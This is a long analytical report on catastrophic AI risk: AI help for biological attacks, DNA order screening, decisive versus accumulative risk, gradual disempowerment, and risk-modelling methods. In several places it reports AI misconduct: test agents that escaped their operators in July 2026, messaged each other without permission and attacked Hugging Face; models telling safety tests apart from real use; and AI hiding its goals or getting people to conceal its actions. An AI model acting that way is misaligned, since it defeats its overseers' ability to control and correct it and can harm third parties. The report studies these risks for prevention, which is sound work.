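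The same forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of the first answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%. Still, both medians are far below 1.5%, even though AI had already passed the written test and this definition of an outbreak is broader. The panels were different, but this suggests that forecasters no longer think passing the written test signals a fivefold increase in risk.

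Parry and colleagues also asked what would follow if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. The median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and at 50% success it was 1.3%. These answers roughly fit a formula in which 0.2 percentage points of risk are fixed and another 0.1 points grow in proportion to novices' success rate, which gives 0.7% for fivefold success and 1.2% for tenfold. On this reading, about two-thirds of the original 0.3% comes from sources that better help for novices would not affect, such as skilled attackers and accidents, which they count as human-caused. The formula is only a rough guide, because a group's median need not reflect how any one member reasons.

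Trials of newer models have mostly tested planning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small, the results were not statistically significant and one result was a significant outlier. Comparing two AI models is also a poor way to measure how much either helps beyond the internet alone. Reflection has begun trials in real laboratories.

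### What the safety report and system cards conclude

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and backed by more than 30 countries, found that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, according to a summary by Fattahi (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This figure does not measure how likely anyone is to misuse the tools. The report also warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities, and that safety tests are becoming less reliable because models are learning to distinguish them from real use. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) describes "a fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research since the previous edition.

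Anthropic's system cards use two levels of biological and chemical risk. A model at the lower level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at the lower level but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at the same level, again with some uncertainty.

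MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the newest automated test for the higher level dated from May 2026, before either model came out. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research have to apply for access.

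OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI applied the safeguards for this level to the model in 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it. OpenAI also treats the models covered in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* and *GPT-5.6 August update* as High. A High rating can therefore be a precaution, so the number of High ratings is weak evidence of how many models would help a novice succeed.

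### Is practical skill still the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that a lack of information rarely stops an attacker, because much of the information is already public and the hard part is making an experiment work. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) examined research on both assistants and design tools, and judged the existing studies to be at an early stage and often speculative. They argue that a claim of increased risk needs a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust test of that account.

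The trial by Hong and colleagues provides a test that had been missing, and it supports the sceptics on novices. AI improved accuracy about fourfold on computer-based tasks but produced no clear gain in the laboratory. However, a lack of practical skill is not an absolute barrier, since nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks, and more might have done so with more time. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and its tasks only modelled the process of making a virus.

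The newer evidence mostly concerns people with training. In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise planned a difficult virology task. *Section 2* reports that their average score was 0.27 without AI and up to 0.68 with Mythos Preview. Plans made with that model still had an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, reports that a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios produced no plan that was both much better because of AI and credible enough to carry out. The model tended to choose complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably identify which would work.

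The sceptics could still be right, because people who write better plans with AI may be unable to carry them out. But these results weaken the sceptics' argument about people who already have laboratory skills, because practical skill is not what holds them back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also lists AI-run automated laboratories among its concerns, and these could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models, and with experienced participants as well as novices, could settle much of the dispute. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

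### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. The check happens when an attacker tries to obtain materials, so it can stop them however much AI helped with earlier steps. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked with four of these companies to test whether the software could recognise proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them.

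The software could not reliably recognise the altered versions and missed thousands of them. Wittmann and colleagues then developed and deployed patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals. The study did not test whether the designed proteins would work, so the number of missed versions does not measure how many were real threats.

If several suppliers rely on similar software, such a weakness is a common cause of failure, but one repair can also help them all.

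One expert whom the Science Media Centre asked about the study pointed out that the software screens for known proteins of concern, and that it would also have to predict the danger of new proteins that people might create, deliberately or by accident. The repair doesn't solve this harder problem, which is one reason to have other layers of control. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who co-wrote the *Science* study, recommends multiple layers, including checks by equipment makers on their own customers.

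### An organism nobody can recall

A runaway epidemic is not, by itself, a loss of control over AI, though people sometimes use the term "loss of control" for both runaway epidemics and runaway AI systems. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether switching off every AI system would stop the harm. It would not stop an organism that is already spreading, because the organism copies itself and no longer depends on whatever helped its makers.

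An epidemic and a loss of control over AI can each happen without the other. An assistant could follow a malicious user's instructions and help cause an uncontrolled epidemic while its developer remained able to shut it down at any moment. Conversely, the OpenAI agent that escaped from a security test in July 2026 got beyond its operators' control without any organism being involved. Estimates of the chance of an epidemic, such as the 1.5% above, therefore do not measure the chance of losing control over AI.

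People may be able to contain a released organism even if they cannot retrieve it. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, and vaccines and isolation then prevent half of those infections, the loop gain falls to 0.75 new infections per case and the outbreak fades. A designed protein cannot copy itself, so the harm it can do is limited by how much of it someone makes.

The two dangers could combine if an AI system outside human control helped create a pathogen, or if an epidemic incapacitated the people who oversee AI. In the first case, shutting down the AI would prevent it from doing further harm, but health workers would still have to stop the outbreak.

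## How several disruptions could end in loss of human control

Researchers have described ways in which many smaller harms, such as fake reports, biased decisions and epidemics, could leave people permanently unable to govern their own affairs. In one account society collapses, and in another it prospers while people gradually lose their influence over it. Most stories about losing control to AI begin with one extremely capable system that seizes power, but no single system has to cause all of these smaller harms.

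### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a possible outcome that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause such an outcome. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In the standard example, someone tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers resources and gets rid of the people who might switch it off, because both steps would help it achieve almost any goal.

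According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Many AI systems would each damage a few parts of society, and the damage would combine where those parts depend on one another. Researchers usually class misinformation and discrimination as social risks, separate from existential ones. If the hypothesis is right, researchers who keep the two categories separate could miss how social risks lead to existential ones.

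Loop gain helps explain why the build-up might go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that amplifying loops in a society contribute a gain of 1.2 and its corrections contribute −0.7. The net gain is 0.5, so the total effect of a shock is twice its initial effect. If five disruptions each weaken the corrections by 0.1, the total effect of the same shock rises to 2.5 times its initial effect after the first disruption, then 3.3, 5 and 10 times after the next three. After the fifth, the gain is 1 and the shock no longer fades. The first two disruptions made little visible difference, although they were as large as the others.

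Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. By then, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals control networks of hijacked household devices. Mass surveillance has eroded trust and rights in democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The crisis then unfolds as follows:

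1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable collapse.
3. The economic losses set off protests and riots.
4. Years of disinformation have divided people, which hampers efforts to restore order.
5. Flaws in AI systems that were minor in normal times become serious, and failures spread to healthcare and communications.
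6. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and recovery may become impossible.

This scenario is a poor test of the hypothesis because its trigger is so severe. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile, but a simultaneous attack on the power supply of three continents would be a disaster in any society. Finding out how much the earlier damage contributed would require comparing the outcome with that of the same attack on a healthy society. Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations of this kind but does not run any.

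The claim that the collapse would be permanent also needs more support. Earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would last, since most of the disrupted trade and travel later resumed.

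### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a disaster. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately influence these systems, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it.

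People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because employers need their labour. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs guards willing to follow orders. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and states would no longer need people in the same way. Those that insisted on human involvement would tend to lose out to competitors that did not. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did what its owner asked.

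Expectations could speed up the process. If people think AI will soon take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it and fewer employers will pay for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to protect people from such changes in the economy could move the problem instead of solving it. If AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. The comparison shows that the danger is real but not that it is inevitable. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and it still taxes its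 citizens heavily.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of influence over what the economy produces and what the state does shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Owning shares in those businesses might not protect them enough. The paper cites an argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

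The paper makes a good case that people's usefulness protects them, but it does not estimate how much influence they would keep if they were no longer useful. Laws, habits and organisations such as trade unions might last long after the economic need for human labour fell. The argument also depends on AI replacing people in almost all roles. If people remained essential in even a few important ones, they would keep some bargaining power.

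The warning signs would differ between the two accounts. Before an accumulative collapse, services fail more often and take longer to restore. During gradual disempowerment, services may work better than ever, while the economy grows faster, crime falls and public administration speeds up. A government that monitored only outages and accidents could see a collapse coming but mistake gradual disempowerment for progress. Survivors of a collapse would also know what they had lost and could try to rebuild it, whereas after gradual disempowerment there may be nothing broken to repair.

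### An outbreak, bad information and a shared AI system

The dangers in the last three sections could also meet in a single emergency. In this illustrative example, each of the following events has a 2% chance of happening in a given year:

1. A serious outbreak begins. AI may have helped someone cause it, but a natural outbreak would have the same effect here.
2. Public information becomes unreliable. Health officials cannot tell real reports from fakes, and many people ignore true advice.
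3. Officials across the country let one biased AI system decide where tests, medicines and hospital beds go, and they cannot readily replace it.

If the events are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million.

But an outbreak encourages rumours and leaves officials less time to check them, so suppose it raises the chance of the second event to 20%. Officials who are short of staff and can't trust incoming reports then have a strong reason to let an AI system sort them. Suppose the outbreak and the bad information together raise the chance of the third event to 50%. The chance of all three is now 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2 in a thousand, which is 250 times higher.

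The separate estimates can all be correct in both cases. The overall chance of unreliable information can still be 2% if the chance is about 1.6% in years without an outbreak.

The factor of 250 depends on the two conditional probabilities. If they were 5% and 10% instead of 20% and 50%, the chance of all three events would be 1 in 10,000, or 12.5 times the independent figure. Even with the higher values, nine out of ten outbreaks would not lead to both of the other events.

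The combination could also do more damage than the events would separately. If the AI system judges each district's needs by its recorded cases, a district with few testing sites will record few cases, receive fewer tests, and then record even fewer cases. Normally, phone calls from local doctors would reveal the mistake. But officials who have received hundreds of fake calls may ignore the real ones.

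Interactions between disruptions affect estimates of total harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that expected losses from dependent risks can be added together only if each estimate takes the other risks into account. If an outbreak would kill 10,000 people by itself, and unreliable information and misdirected supplies raise the toll to 25,000, a study of the outbreak alone would miss the extra 15,000 deaths. A study of unreliable information in a year without an outbreak would also miss them, since it might kill nobody that year.

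### From an emergency to a lasting loss

At the end of this chain, a government is relying on a bad system in the middle of a crisis. That falls well short of a lasting loss of human control, because the outbreak will end and officials can then look for a replacement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. It argues that permanence needs separate evidence. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic way back remains, and a failure to recover by a certain date is not enough.

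The chain leads most naturally towards the loss of influence, because of dependence. An organisation may have the legal right to switch off an AI system, and physical access to it, but be unable to do so in practice because nothing else can do the work. For the emergency to end in a lasting loss of control, several more things would have to go wrong:

- Officials keep the system after the outbreak ends.
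- The staff who could do its work leave or lose their skills, and nobody maintains an alternative.
- The same happens in most other essential services and in most countries, so there is nowhere to turn for help.
- People lose the means to build replacements and never regain them.

Suppose these steps have chances of 50%, 20%, 5% and 10%, each given that the earlier ones have happened. All four would then follow the emergency one time in 2,000. Since the emergency has an annual chance of 2 in 1,000, the annual chance of the whole sequence is one in a million. But if widespread dependence made each of the last two steps 50% likely, the annual chance would be 1 in 20,000, or 50 times higher. Assessors have no evidence to help them choose between these figures, because no modern society has gone through the last two steps.

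A permanent loss could also happen without any emergency, so the total risk has two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss | catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe).

The accumulative hypothesis concerns permanent loss that follows a catastrophe, and gradual disempowerment mostly concerns permanent loss without one. For illustration, suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and a 10% chance of being permanent if it does, and that there is a 0.1% chance of permanent loss without one. The total is 0.2%. Better disaster recovery that cut the 10% to 1% would lower the total to 0.11%. Even perfect recovery would leave the 0.1% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe.

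### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Outside investigators found that 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. It took OpenAI until 20 July to find evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

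The agents joined gradually, so the incident shows that harmful behaviour can spread widely among agents before their developer notices. It does not show how readily agents picked up the behaviour from each other, because agents with similar models and tasks might have done the same thing without any contact. The incident is also weak evidence about permanent loss of control, because no essential service depended on these agents and OpenAI therefore had no reason to keep them running.

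### Would institutions adapt in time?

Many critics accept that AI will cause serious accidents but expect institutions to contain and learn from them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In their view, the best protection against catastrophe is resilience, including the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harms.

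Much of their argument depends on organisations being slow to adopt new methods where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. If health agencies are equally cautious, they will rarely hand an emergency over to a new AI system, and the 50% in the worked chain is far too high.

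Another of their examples, an AI tool for detecting sepsis, is less reassuring. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why adoption has to be slow, but hospitals were already using the tool when its poor performance came to light. In an emergency, they would have even less time for testing.

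Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because automated trading spread over years and then failed within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an example of successful adaptation, because it led to new curbs on trading. Both readings are reasonable. The crash shows that institutions can learn from a sudden failure if they can see it and survive it. But gradual disempowerment might not be visible, and a society may not survive a permanent collapse to learn from it.

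Chin's example of sudden loss of control is the 1973 military coup in Chile, which led to 17 years of dictatorship. Chileans eventually regained their democracy, so although the loss was terrible, neither precedent is an example of permanent loss.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute the pace of change. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits constrain its progress, and that people can control it safely even if its goals differ from theirs. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events have already contradicted some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion and forecasting. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters support the point about persuasion. But the same article concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right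 than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. If so, gradual disempowerment would have to continue past 2035, since it depends on AI replacing human labour.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and do not put probabilities on others. They could be right about it even if a much worse outcome, the kind of risk at issue here, had a 5% chance. According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they respond that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because these lack the kind of data that insurers use to set prices. They argue that governments should instead reduce the uncertainty through research and monitoring, and take measures that help however AI develops.

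This is sensible advice where such measures exist. But the summary also lists resilience measures that assume AI remains under human control, and these offer little protection if it does not. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, say of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks that "We have work to do but we're on track". Whether that is true depends on how quickly AI improves as well as on what institutions do, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, institutions can get better and still fall behind.

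Resilience could help against gradual disempowerment too, if it includes keeping the skills and legal powers people would need to take decisions back. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, has since said that their original essay should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with diffuse risks. This narrows their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues, who also want to strengthen human influence but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

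### Survival and control

Another reason for optimism is that people are hard to wipe out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, describes a 2025 study of whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they considered nuclear war, disease and climate change.

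They concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. They judged extinction through engineered diseases or extreme warming to be very difficult but not impossible. An AI system would have to meet four conditions:

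- It has extinction as an objective.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing.
- It can keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone.

The study did not count the collapse of society as extinction, so its results provide little evidence about whether people could lose control and survive. An AI system that met the second condition would probably have escaped human control already. The study therefore suggests that extinction would be difficult to cause even after a major loss of control, but this is not a reason to think that such a loss is unlikely.

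The Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI system in control would not need to hurry. Communities that survived an initial attack by isolating themselves might not survive centuries of further attempts. This is a good answer to the argument that people are too widely dispersed to kill all at once. But it assumes that people would never regain control, and survivors would have the same centuries to try. They might succeed if the AI system still needed people to repair its machines or supply its power.

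Some researchers reject the focus on resilience altogether. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and that extinction could be more likely than not. The first point is true of measures that help only survivors, but not of measures that stop a failure from spreading, since these make extinction less likely. The second point is a personal forecast and does not explain why attempts to recover would fail.

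### Evidence that would favour each side

Some of this disagreement could be tested well before a catastrophe. The table gives possible observations.

| Question | Would favour recovery | Would favour lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| How do essential services adopt AI? | Long trials, even under pressure | Rushed adoption that nobody reviews later |
| Can staff work without it? | Successful drills with the AI switched off | Drills that fail, or that managers consider too risky to attempt |
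| What happens after an emergency? | Officials withdraw temporary systems | Temporary systems become permanent |
| What happens as AI replaces workers? | Voters can still change policy | Governments respond less to voters as they rely less on income tax |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of laws. These would show how much people have delegated, but not whether they have been disempowered. A company that lets AI make 90% of its decisions might still be able to reverse any of them within a day, while a company that delegates only 10% might be unable to take them back. A drill with the AI switched off would reveal this difference, whereas the share of delegated decisions would make the first company look more worrying.

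Recovery rates can also be misleading. Suppose a country without safeguards would have 100 serious AI failures and recover quickly from 95 of them. Safeguards would prevent 80 of those 95 and 2 of the other 5. The country would then recover quickly from 15 of the 18 remaining failures, so its recovery rate would fall from 95% to 83%. It would look less resilient, although it would have fewer failures of both kinds.

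## Choosing where to break the chain

An assessment is accurate enough to guide a decision if correcting its likely errors would not change the decision. For example, two estimates of a risk may differ tenfold, but if the same safeguard is the best choice under both, a government can build it without knowing which estimate is closer to the truth.

### What an assessment needs

A useful assessment states a checkable outcome, such as officials being unable to withdraw an AI system within 30 days, and identifies the events it treats as independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current models of AI risk assume independent inputs, usually without good reason. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection,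 so the two abilities would be correlated. Adding inputs to a model makes the problem worse, because five inputs form ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs form 45.

Using ranges shows how much the result depends on guesswork. In the previous section, the chain from an outbreak to unreliable information to dependence on a biased AI system had an illustrative chance of 2 in 1,000 a year. If unreliable information follows 10% to 30% of outbreaks, and dependence on a biased AI system follows in 25% to 75% of those cases, the chance is between 0.5 and 4.5 in 1,000 a year.

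The whole chain would happen about once in 500 years, so nobody can check it against experience, but researchers can use near misses to test its links. If unreliable information followed 20% of outbreaks, the chance of never seeing it in 20 independent outbreaks would be about 1%, compared with 36% if it followed 5%. Records from many countries could therefore help distinguish the two rates, although outbreaks in the same pandemic are not independent. Jackson and colleagues note that such near misses are poorly documented for AI. They also suggest checking single inputs with controlled trials, such as trials of how much AI helps novice hackers.

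The workshop did not resolve how to validate a model of catastrophe. Validation requires comparing the model with outcomes, but the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. Assessors can at least vary each input and check whether the conclusion changes, though a model whose conclusion stays the same can still be wrong.

### Scenarios or networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals for modelling AI risk. The first, scenario-based estimation, starts with a particular attacker, target and method. Assessors estimate how often someone tries the attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They begin with historical data, then ask experts how an AI model's test scores would change each number. The result is a range for the annual damage. The second uses a Bayesian network of threats and defences to estimate whether a threat has crossed a threshold that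 should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

The scenario method is better at finding the step where a defence would help most. But it covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so its total risk estimate tends to be a lower bound, which can help rank safeguards but cannot show that a system is safe. The network represents dependence between events more naturally, which suits the outbreak chain, where the main uncertainty is how far one event raises the chance of the next. Both approaches usually describe risk at a single point in time, so their results can become outdated as attackers and defenders adapt.

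The comparison, co-written by researchers behind both proposals, does not conclude that either is better. It recommends using several models, because two models that disagree about the total damage may still rank the possible safeguards in the same order. That agreement is reassuring only if the models differ in the assumptions that matter, because two models that take their inputs from the same experts can share a mistake.

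### A one-in-eight estimate

A June 2026 preprint estimated a 12.8% chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. It used a *bowtie diagram*, which places a fault tree to the left of the feared event, an event tree to the right, and barriers on both sides.

The left side has six threats, from AI that improves itself to malicious misuse. For each threat, the calculation multiplies its probability by the failure rates of two or three barriers, then adds the six results. For instance, an AI system that hides its real goals has a 20% probability, and the three barriers against it fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, so this path contributes 2.7 percentage points. A Monte Carlo simulation repeated the calculation 1,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range around its central value.

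Most of these inputs are loose inferences from other people's opinions. The notes for a figure often include the words "no direct quote." The failure rate for containment comes partly from role-playing games in which one person tries to talk another into releasing an imaginary AI. All 17 preventive barriers, from an off switch to an international agreement, have the same margin of ten percentage points either way, which looks more like a convention than a measure of uncertainty. Some threat probabilities also draw on experts' overall estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, so the preprint's agreement with expert opinion is weak confirmation. If those experts had already allowed for safeguards, the calculation counts the safeguards twice.

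The interval is narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high and low values tend to cancel out. If all the inputs were too high or too low together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%. The calculation also assumes that barriers fail independently. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the central inputs would give about 38%. The preprint states this assumption and warns that correlated failures could raise the risk, but its interval does not include this possibility.

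The preprint also misinterprets its severity figure. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if people lose control, and takes this as a sign that mitigation would usually work. But its formula already multiplies severity by the chance of losing control, so the figure averages in cases where people stay in control. Dividing 1.85 by that chance, 12.8%, gives about 14, which is off the scale because the method adds the severities of six overlapping consequences.

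The diagram is still useful as a checklist. Malicious misuse has the lowest starting probability of the six threats but contributes about a fifth of the total because it has only two barriers, which is a good reason to look for a third. The ranking of barriers is less useful because every barrier was varied by the same margin, so the ranking largely reflects how the diagram was drawn. Varying alignment techniques changed the total by 10.5% either way, compared with about 4% for access controls, but alignment techniques appear on three paths and access controls on only one.

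### Comparing interventions

Halving the chance of an outbreak in the illustrative chain lowers the chance of all three events from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Instead reducing the chance that unreliable information follows an outbreak, from 20% to 5%, lowers it to 0.5 in 1,000. The second measure does more because it cuts a probability to a quarter rather than a half. Halving any of the three probabilities would halve the result, wherever it comes in the chain.

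The ranking can change if the aim is to save lives. Suppose an outbreak alone kills 10,000 people, the full chain kills 25,000, and unreliable information causes no extra deaths unless the third event follows.

| Measure (illustrative) | Annual chance of the full chain | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 in 10,000 | 230 |
| Halve the chance of an outbreak | 10 in 10,000 | 115 |
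| Cut unreliable information after an outbreak from 20% to 5% | 5 in 10,000 | 208 |
| Cut dependence on the AI system from 50% to 10% | 4 in 10,000 | 206 |

Preventing outbreaks would now save far more lives than the information measure, because nine out of ten outbreaks kill people without leading to the other two events. The information measure would save more lives only if the full chain added over 200,000 deaths to the outbreak's own toll. This comparison leaves out the benefits of reliable information when there is no outbreak.

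Costs and uncertainty can also reverse the ranking when the only aim is to prevent the chain. The information measure removes 1.5 times as much risk as halving outbreaks, so it is worse value if it costs more than 1.5 times as much. It also removes less risk on average if it has less than a two-thirds chance of working and does nothing when it fails, while the outbreak measure is certain to work. If unreliable information already follows only 8% of outbreaks, reducing this to 5% removes less than 40% of the risk, compared with 50% for halving outbreaks.

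Using both measures would reduce the chance to 2.5 in 10,000. But once outbreaks are half as common, the information measure removes only half as much risk as it would alone. A government that has paid for one measure should therefore recalculate the value of the other.

People may also change their behaviour in response to a safeguard. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to regulation in ways that often move harm somewhere less visible, and recommends simulating policies before adopting them. For example, strict identity checks on an emergency hotline might stop fake calls but drive frightened witnesses to private chat groups, so officials would learn less even though the hotline's records had improved. Paz's argument is mostly theoretical, so it does not show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to measure harm outside the regulated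 channel too.

### Safeguards and their side effects

Safeguards are harder to keep independent when AI and infrastructure rely on each other. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) notes that AI is becoming essential to power grids and communications networks but also needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run. A grid operator who needs a remote AI model to restart the grid could find that the model's data centre has no power. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene. They want utilities and governments to act now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

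A backup helps only if whatever destroys the original cannot reach it, as PocketOS discovered when one command deleted both. If nobody notices a fault for three months, every backup made during that time may also contain it, so organisations need older copies and practice in restoring them, although each copy is another target for thieves.

Using several suppliers makes a total outage less likely but a partial one more likely. Suppose two suppliers each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a year, and their outages are independent. The chance that both have one that year is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Staff also have to understand and protect two systems. Since different companies' models often make the same mistakes, using several suppliers protects better against outages than against errors.

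An automatic pause gives people time to think, as the five-second halt did during the flash crash. It works best where stopping is safe. A trading system can stop, but if a system that balances a power grid stops, something else must take over immediately. If a pause is too easy to trigger, an attacker can use it to shut down the service. If organisations pause separately, they may push their work onto others that are already struggling.

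Manual operation requires people who know how to do the work. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that if people expect permanent automation soon, training could decline, as Kulveit and colleagues also describe, and leave too few qualified workers. If 10% of qualified staff left each year and nobody trained replacements, only about a third would remain after ten years. A reserve could fill the gap, but its members would need regular practice on current equipment. Drills also carry some risk, because people working without AI are slower and make mistakes too.

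Spare capacity stops small delays from building up. In a simple model of a queue with one worker and random arrivals, a case takes on average five times its handling time to get through if the worker is busy 80% of the time, and 20 times if the figure is 95%. Spare capacity is hard to keep because it looks like waste in a quiet year, and managers are tempted to cut it or fill it with routine work.

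These measures also have to withstand deliberate attack, because an attacker who can plan ahead will look for the backup as well as the main system. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, says that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses in industrial equipment. The coalition wants US policy on AI security to make keeping essential services running a central aim.

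### Early warnings

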